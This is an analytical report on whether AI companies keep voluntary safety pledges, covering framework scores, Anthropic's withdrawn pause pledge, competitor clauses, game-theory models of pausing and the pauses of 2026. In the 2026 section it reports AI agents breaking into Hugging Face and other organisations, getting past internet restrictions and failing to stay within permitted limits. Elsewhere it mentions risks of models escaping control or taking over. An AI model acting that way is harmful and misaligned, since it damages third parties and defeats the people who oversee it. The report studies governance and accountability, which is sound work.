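The highest scores seem to have more to do with the kind of company than with signing early. The six highest scorers were all July companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They were large companies at or near the frontier, with safety staff and a habit of publishing technical reports. Inflection, the only July company outside the forum, scored 37%, no better than the weakest of the September group. Joining the forum earned a company some points directly, because it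 counts as a way of sharing information about risks. But that affects at most two of the 30 indicators, or 7 percentage points, and members led non-members by 34 points. The evidence against early signing as the explanation is limited, because it depends on Inflection alone.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Anyone can check whether a company kept this promise by looking for its published framework.

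In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with published frameworks. By November 2025, at least 12 had published or announced one, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists 12 companies that kept their promise to publish a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It names six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

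IBM and Samsung also signed at Seoul but appear in neither group. That leaves ten of the original 16 signatories with a published framework. The other two companies on the list of 12, Magic and Nvidia, joined later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, still urged Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish a full framework.

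It is generous to say that xAI kept its pledge. The company published its final framework in August 2025, six months late, and dropped the specific capability thresholds it had set in an earlier draft. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Outsiders could have used the draft to point out that xAI had crossed its own limits, but the final version has no such limits. xAI also missed a commitment in its framework to share Grok 4's test results, because it released the model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

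The number of frameworks tripled in little more than a year after the Seoul promise, which suggests that the promise helped. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, have not published frameworks, but neither have 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, which did sign. All five companies are Chinese, so where a company is based may matter more than whether it signed. Lawmakers in Europe and California were also starting to require frameworks by 2025, so it is hard to attribute the whole increase to the promise.

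### How much the frameworks promise

A company could meet the Seoul deadline with a document that committed it to very little. Working at SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the process. A framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

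One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept for each kind of harm, for example as a number of deaths from biological weapons or an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks. All 12 companies scored below 25% on this criterion. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" that nobody can measure.

Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, not the February 2026 rewrite. Cohere had the lowest score, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, triple the median.

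Suppose there were only two companies and two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 80% and 0% while the other scored 0% and 60%. Their averages would be 40% and 30%, but the "peer ceiling" would be 70%, the average for a company that copied the better practice on each criterion. A company could reach the ceiling using only practices that at least one company has already written down. The ceiling may be slightly too high, though, because scoring involves judgement and the highest of 12 scores will sometimes be too generous.

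The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest for governance, at 75% against 20%. Low scores here are harder to excuse than low scores on estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, which nobody yet knows how to do. Other industries have appointed senior risk officers and involved internal auditors for decades. Only Anthropic described a risk officer's role in detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

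The low overall scores partly reflect a demanding standard, and other standards give very different results. Just before the Bletchley summit in 2023, the British government published 42 recommended practices, and six leading companies released their safety policies on the same day. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ai safety policies*, 15 academics and other experts compared the policies with the practices and found that no company met more than 82% of them, which is short of full compliance but far above 34%.

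A low score for a framework also doesn't mean the company broke a promise. If anything, vague promises are harder to break. Cohere committed to less than Anthropic did, so it has fewer promises to break, and a simple count of breaches would make Cohere look more honest. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

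A company can also rank higher on its written commitments than on its safety practices. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta's framework slightly above Google DeepMind's, at 21% against 20%, because it makes firmer commitments. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped the third-placed company, G42, write its framework.

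### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest of these assessments. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to plans for controlling systems more capable than people. Each expert graded the areas closest to their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the area grades.

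Anthropic got the top grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed. No company did better than D+ on existential safety, meaning its preparations for the most extreme risks. Four companies' grades had fallen since the previous edition, from winter 2025, and only Meta's had risen. The institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so tougher questions may explain some of the decline.

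The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. In early December 2026, it was campaigning on its website under the slogan "Fighting for a human future", and the summer edition was still the latest one there. One of that edition's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Another is whether the company completed the institute's own survey, which four of the nine didn't. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute or ignoring its questions. The institute left the grading to outsiders, including well-known academics such as Stuart Russell, but one of them founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

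The grades are weak evidence of whether companies keep their word, because only one indicator directly measures how well they kept a set of pledges, the Seoul commitments. Mistral, which signed at Seoul and published no framework, got the same F as DeepSeek, which never promised one. Giving both an F may be fair as a guide to whom to trust with a dangerous technology, but it doesn't show that only Mistral broke a promise to publish a framework.

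The institute's evidence on promises that companies have reversed is more useful here. Besides weakened pause pledges, the institute describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their AI and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. All four now seek defence partnerships. The companies revised these pledges rather than missing them, but people who joined or bought from a company because of its ban have still lost what they relied on.

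Anthropic did keep its remaining limits. According to the Future of Life Institute, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Interviewers later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A company that can't see how a customer uses its model can't be sure it is keeping its promises about that use.

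### Why the scores are hard to interpret

Wang and colleagues' scores can be too harsh, because a company gets no points for work it doesn't describe. For example, Adobe runs internal red-teaming on its image generator but got no point because it didn't say which risks the tests cover. Amazon lost a point because it described its red-teaming but didn't publish the results.

AI companies may be disclosing less than they used to. The Brazilian business magazine Exame reports in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Academics compile the index to measure how much AI companies disclose about their main models. They had added new questions and companies, so the two years are not fully comparable. But if companies are publishing less, they will do worse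 on any checklist like Wang and colleagues', even if they behave as before.

The scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company also did something that undermined the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, although the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

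On a yes-or-no indicator, a company earns the same point for a hurried test as for a careful one. OpenAI, for example, got full marks for red-teaming and another point for reporting its safety evaluations. Yet Transformer cites a Washington Post article reporting that the company rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

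Independent inspectors could confirm good work that a company keeps private and expose poor work that it describes well. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that voluntary testing would eventually have to give way to "external assessments with teeth".

Even perfect inspection wouldn't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. A company that red-teamed its models before July 2023 and continued afterwards kept its promise, but it might have done the same without it. Researchers would need to compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, or compare each signatory's conduct before and after signing. None of these studies makes either comparison. The first would be difficult because nearly every leading American developer signed. For the second, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making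 a commitment, listing what they have done about each part of it. The White House didn't ask for such reports in 2023.

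## Why did AI companies withdraw their pledges to pause?

Anthropic, the first AI company to publish a safety framework, dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. By then, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had worded their frameworks so that their rivals' conduct could affect which safeguards they had to apply.

Critics reply that people relied on the pledge and now have less reason to believe the next one. But OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training later in 2026, so companies sometimes pause without a pledge.

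### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe, by which Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required Anthropic to put security measures in place before training such a model, and to take further measures before releasing it.

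Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could build more capable models before it could meet these requirements. To avoid crossing a threshold by accident, it planned to test a model each time the model's effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided the warning would be tested again after its effective compute grew fourfold, still within the sixfold margin.

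If a model set off the warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the warning turned out to be too cautious, it could resume after designing better tests and updating the policy. Otherwise it would wait until it had defined the next safety level and put the security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, it would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

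Other passages made the promise look firm. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two, and it committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also said it would leave other companies' language models out of the comparison when measuring how much risk a model added, to avoid a race to the bottom. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

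The terms for amending the policy were looser. The board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors, as long as Anthropic published the change before it took effect. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental. It described only one situation that might justify a substantial loosening, an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and said it would consult governments first. But these were only expectations, and under the update process the board could still make a large change for some other reason.

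### Three years of revisions

The first major revision, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but made it depend more on the company's judgement. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the danger thresholds. It also allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three, and dropped the sixfold margin because the science was not yet good enough to determine the right margin.

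The same revision greatly widened Anthropic's competitor clause, a term that lets a company relax a safeguard, or not pause, depending on what rivals do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), published by the British research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the change. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, on the grounds that doing so would add little risk. In return, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic had ruled out a similar comparison with rivals a year earlier.

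In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had models at the level below. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that dangerous users were more likely to get around its safeguards with a jailbreak. Eight days after narrowing the standard, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Time inconsistency would lead us to expect companies to loosen promises shortly before they apply, though the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the standard because it couldn't meet it.

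Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Williams and Freund also note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic no longer promises security strong enough to stop states from stealing its models. It now only recommends such security for the industry as a whole.

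Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, the official who oversees the policy, and a channel for staff to report violations. It added a Risk Report, due every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it is going ahead. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals that Anthropic describes as public but not "hard commitments".

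Anthropic has kept a much narrower pledge to pause, which covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that plausibly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are worse. The company concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies.

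Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals are careful or far behind. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because that uncertainty used to be a reason to keep the safeguards and now releases Anthropic from its promise to delay.

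Anthropic revised the policy four more times in under five months, twice in April 2026, once in May and once in July (version 3.4). It had made three revisions in the 29 months before version 3.0. Anthropic described the first of the four as mostly clarifying, though that revision included a statement that the company might consider pausing even where the policy did not require it.

### Competitor clauses at other companies

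By October 2025, at least six companies had safety frameworks that referred to rivals' models, explicitly or by implication. The clauses at four of these companies differ considerably from one another in the versions that Williams and colleagues examined.

| Company and date of framework | Operative words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | May weaken safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
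| OpenAI, April 2025 | "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | May weaken safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival's are not comparable |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "may be adjusted" | May lower security if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | "would not occur without this particular model" | Treats a model as critical only if the threat depends on that model |

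OpenAI attached the most conditions. To lower its safeguards, it must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition prevents two companies from both lowering their safeguards and citing each other, as they could if both had Anthropic's 2025 clause, because each would need stronger safeguards than the other.

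In its earlier, broader version from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of all its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line seven months later. Read literally, Meta's wording would exclude two equally dangerous models released by different companies, because a terrorist could use either and the attack wouldn't depend on one in particular. However, Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies its test.

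The reasoning behind these clauses is plausible. If a terrorist can already get help from one model, making a second one safer may achieve little. But a company that relies on this argument has to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies struggle to measure capability and the strength of safeguards even for their own models, and competitors have reasons to keep their safeguards secret.

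Even with perfect information, a second unsafe model may add risk. The terrorist might not know about the first model, might find it harder to use, or might get further by combining the two. The risk of accidents grows with the number of users. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. Williams and colleagues also warn that one careless company could lead all the others to lower their safeguards, or that many small reductions, each defensible alone, could add up to a large one.

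### The case for dropping the pledge

Anthropic attributes the withdrawal to a collective action problem. It argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses to build safeguards while the rest carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Kaplan denied that the change was a U-turn.

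Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues more broadly against rigid promises because he thinks companies don't yet know enough to choose good ones. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause for years once its models reached the higher thresholds, because nobody could build the required safeguards in time. That put pressure on staff to conclude that a model had not reached a threshold, or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

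Karnofsky also expects a long period in which nobody can show whether a model is safe or dangerous. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, he says, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If a company paused during such a period, he thinks officials would dismiss it as alarmist and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire.

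Karnofsky believes the old policy did help where its goals were difficult but achievable. Making Claude resistant to jailbreaks that could help someone build a biological weapon required work from many parts of the company, and he doubts that this would have happened without a public target. The Roadmap should preserve that pressure without the threat of a shutdown. One early result is encouraging, although Anthropic both set the goal and graded the result. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 it met a goal due in January 2027, to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined.

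Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the competitor clause to avoid pausing, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because a company that wanted to use the clause would be tempted to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was false. They still worry that Anthropic largely assesses itself and that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the reports. They also think that a company which blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

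### The case against

Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's candour and thinks it better to announce the change early than on the day the pledge applied. He doesn't claim that Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. But he objects that Anthropic made a promise it was always likely to break and benefited from it, and he thinks it should now face the consequences of breaking it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz quotes, writes that Anthropic and its staff benefited from the pledge by using it to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Oliver Habryka, another critic, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. In 2023, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told a sceptic that the conditions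 for a pause were "very clear". He now says he meant that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic could never move them.

Drake Thomas, who also works at Anthropic and prefers the new policy, concedes much of this. He writes that the original text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that he and others showed poor judgement in this. But he rejects the charge about regulation, because he thought the aim was to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them.

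The old competitor clause doesn't fully answer the complaint either. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without adequate protection. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic may now cross such a threshold first, even if the extra risk is not small. Anthropic writes in the new policy that the situation it fears, having to stop while others moved ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise because of what it expected rivals to do rather than anything they had done.

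Dropping the pledge also weakens later pledges. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should say "intending" instead of "committed", and that its retreat will make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety. In its index, the Future of Life Institute also counts weakened pause pledges among the promises that companies have reversed. Hermle and Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

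Much of the dispute is about whether Anthropic had good reason to change its policy and whether the company and its staff had described the old one fairly, which are separate questions. Anthropic may well be right that the old policy was unworkable, and even Habryka agrees, but that doesn't justify the earlier descriptions. The collective action problem was also foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic chose to leave rivals' models out of its comparisons. Citing a problem it already knew about is a weaker excuse than citing something it learned later, though Anthropic can fairly claim to have learned how hard it was to write useful thresholds in advance.

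### When is it worth pausing?

A simple game shows why each side can think its position is rational. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for the company whose choice is on the left.

| | Rival pauses | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company proceeds | 3 | 2 |

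Let p be the probability that the rival pauses. A company's expected payoff is 4p if it pauses and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, if it proceeds. Pausing is therefore better only when p is more than two-thirds. Even a company that prefers a joint pause to any other outcome should proceed if it thinks its rival is only 60% likely to pause. Madison thought this kind of distrust kept the American states from paying their share.

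Suppose instead that proceeding alone is worth 5, because the company that carries on captures the market. A company that proceeds can then expect 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Pausing would be better only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. The companies are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by proceeding, whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both paused.

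Anthropic's policy fits the first game, since the company promises to match careful rivals if it can confirm that they are careful. But Karnofsky thinks some competitors would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, as in the second game. If he is right, those rivals will proceed whatever Anthropic does, so p is zero and Anthropic should proceed too.

Mowshowitz worries that such reasoning is self-fulfilling. For example, if the chance that each company pauses is 70%, pausing may be barely worthwhile. If Anthropic then announces that it won't pause alone, and rivals lower their estimate of that chance to 60%, they should all proceed.

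Some critics would also dispute the payoffs. Suppose that if both companies proceed, the resulting disaster is worth −1 to each. Proceeding is then worth 4p − 1 and pausing is worth 4p, so a company does better by pausing even if its rival proceeds. But this assumes that a lone pause prevents some of the harm. Karnofsky doubts that it would, because the rival could cause the disaster by itself. If so, pausing alone would also be worth less than 0.

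Verification changes the first game more than the second. Suppose inspectors could quickly tell a company that its rival had not paused, so that it could resume early and get 1.5 instead of 0. Pausing would then be worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p), and the company should pause if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that its rival will. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by proceeding even if it knows that its rival has stopped, so someone must also impose a penalty. A penalty of 2 for proceeding alone would reduce the company's payoff from 5 to 3, which would make the game the same as the first.

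### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training alone in 2026, although the most pessimistic version of this account implies that no company would ever do so. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In its September post *Path to Astra*, the company said it had also held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. After disclosing that its models had breached three organisations during tests, Anthropic stopped its external hacking evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

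OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got past internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press pointed to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do in internal tests.

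Incidents best explain OpenAI's training pauses, because each pause followed a failure that the company could not dismiss as hypothetical. The uncertainty Karnofsky describes had largely gone, at least for this kind of risk. A company whose agents have just attacked another business also has a practical reason to pause, since it might be responsible for the next attack.

Internal rules may explain more of the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI acted on test results before the public had the model. But a company can act on test results without having promised to, and none of these reports attributes a pause to an earlier pledge. The effect of outside pressure is hard to separate from the effect of the incidents that caused it. Axios reported in September that a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face breach had begun, but OpenAI had already paused once by then.

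In the latest case, by contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an essay on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it had also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the six-week delay. Anthropic would use the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and set up computing systems that better protect its model weights. It would also wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for research on future ones.

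Although Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, its shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A one-day share price is weak evidence, and Amodei described the delays as costly. But the rise suggests that investors saw a short pause as less damaging than the zero payoff a lone pauser gets in the game above. Nolan also noted mounting criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community, so the company may have been trying to repair its reputation.

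None of these pauses tests the 2023 promise, which would have required Anthropic to stop for as long as its safeguards fell short. A company can accept a six-week pause more easily than an indefinite one, and it can choose when to take it. Mowshowitz said in the spring that he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important cost. A six-week delay to one model's training probably doesn't qualify. He also said he had more hope of a company taking a stand in the present than of it keeping a promise to take one later, and the events of 2026 fit that view well.

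### Slowing down together

Companies that are reluctant to stop alone can offer a joint pause. Amodei did this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also called conditionally for a joint slowdown. Such offers suit the first game, in which a company may be willing to pause but needs to believe that its rivals are too.

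In November, Amodei called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In addition to the voluntary White House Accord, which Anthropic had already signed, he wanted mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organisations, risk assessments that cover models used inside the companies, and measures to stop AI from improving itself without human control. Anthropic also plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 as part of its October roadmap, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

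Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also lead a "race to the top" on safety, which encourages its rivals to join both races. He believes that even the best current safety practices are far from adequate. If so, the gains in safety would not justify encouraging the race to superintelligence. He also notes that a company could set a good example from second place.

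A joint slowdown also carries antitrust risk, which has already led to one lawsuit. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. If two developers agreed to delay their next models, a plaintiff could argue that they were withholding products from customers and protecting each other's market share.

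A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), a professional body had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies could reply that they were agreeing on a safety standard, not suppressing competition, and courts treat many industry standards leniently. A common test that each company must pass before release would be easier to defend on those grounds than an agreement not to release anything before a certain date.

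A company may still pause on its own, and rivals may follow its example without an agreement. Companies may also jointly ask the government to require a slowdown, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims. Verification is difficult because a company can't know whether a rival has paused, or whether its safeguards are as good as it claims, without details that competitors should be wary of exchanging directly. An independent evaluator or a government agency could collect these details from each company and publish only whether it had complied.

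## When does reputation hold a company to its word?

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge usually pays no fine, so it mainly risks losing the trust of people it depends on. This risk restrains a company if it expects to need those people for years and thinks they will probably find out about the breach. AI companies often don't meet either condition. Some of their leaders expect the AI race to be decided soon, and outsiders see very little of what happens inside the companies.

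### What trust is worth over time

In the earlier example, a laboratory that broke its promise to delay a model lost a fixed 12 in trust. But trust brings benefits every year, so a company that loses it goes on losing those benefits. Economists model this as a repeated game, in which the same parties deal with each other repeatedly and can punish past behaviour. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, used the idea to explain why firms honour promises that no court enforces.

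Suppose being trusted is worth v a year to a company, in extra sales and easier hiring. Breaking a promise brings a one-time gain, g. With probability q, people catch the company and it loses v in every later year. The company gives next year a weight of δ (a number between 0 and 1), the year after that δ², and so on. The trust it stands to lose is therefore worth δv + δ²v + δ³v + …, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). Since it loses this only if someone catches it, it does better to keep its promise when:

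g ≤ q × δv/(1 − δ)

If v = 10 and δ = 0.9, future trust is worth 9/0.1, or 90. With a 50% chance of being caught, the company will keep its word as long as breaking it would gain 45 or less. If δ is 0.6, future trust is worth 6/0.4, or 15, and the threshold falls to 7.5.

| Chance of being caught | Largest gain resisted if δ = 0.9 | Largest gain resisted if δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1.5 |
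| 50% | 45 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 90 | 15 |

The laboratory in the earlier example stood to lose 30 by waiting. If δ is 0.9, it will wait if the chance of being caught is at least one in three. If δ is 0.6, it will break its promise even if it is certain to be caught. Better monitoring can therefore get a company to keep its promise only if the company cares enough about the future.

δ reflects ordinary impatience, but also the chance that trust will still matter next year. Suppose a company discounts the future by 10% a year, which alone makes δ about 0.91. If it also sees a one-in-three chance each year that someone wins the race to superintelligence, and thinks its reputation will be worthless after that, δ falls to 0.91 × 0.67, or about 0.6. An ordinary company becomes a very short-sighted one just by expecting a decisive race.

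Such a company needn't be greedy. If its leaders believe they are the most careful developer, they may think everyone is best off if they win, and so count that benefit as part of the gain from breaking a promise. Their timescales can also be very short. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) warned that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

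However, a company close to building something dangerous may need the public's tolerance more than ever, which would raise v. Even the winner of a race would still have to deal with governments. This restrains a company only if its leaders believe it, and they may not, because they are the people who most expect AI to change everything.

The formula also assumes that people never trust the company again. If they do so after two years, the company loses only 9 + 8.1, or 17.1, even with δ at 0.9. With a 50% chance of being caught, the threshold drops from 45 to about 8.6. Quick forgiveness therefore weakens a promise almost as much as an approaching race does.

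### Who can punish an AI company?

Madison doubted that concern for reputation would restrain people who needed only local approval. An AI company needs the approval of its staff, customers, investors and, to some extent, officials. These groups see different parts of what the company does, and not all of them want it to be cautious.

Employees are best placed to know whether a test took place and whether anyone acted on the result, and skilled researchers have leverage because they are hard to replace. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI weapons. This is probably the clearest case of staff changing an AI company's conduct, although Google dropped the weapons ban in 2025.

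A resignation can also reveal a broken promise without getting the company to keep it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that, according to people familiar with the team's work, the team never received it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team.

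That same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or lose shares they had already earned. Publicity led OpenAI to abandon the practice within days, but this was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a fifth of its computing power would have been.

Staff pressure grew in 2026, but its effect is hard to isolate. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. In October KSL, an American broadcaster, carried a report that an Anthropic engineer had quit and called for a pause before the chief executives of both companies called for slower progress. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two other reasons for his change of mind, the speed of AI progress and the Hugging Face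 attack. Endorsing a conditional letter also requires very little of a company.

Amodei thinks recruitment influences companies more than people realise. In his November essay, he writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he says, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, and he has an obvious interest in the story. Mowshowitz adds that candidates might cite a practice to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters to recruits.

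Employees don't always use their power for safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many of them held shares whose value depended on the company's success. Investors also pressed for his return, and he was back within five days.

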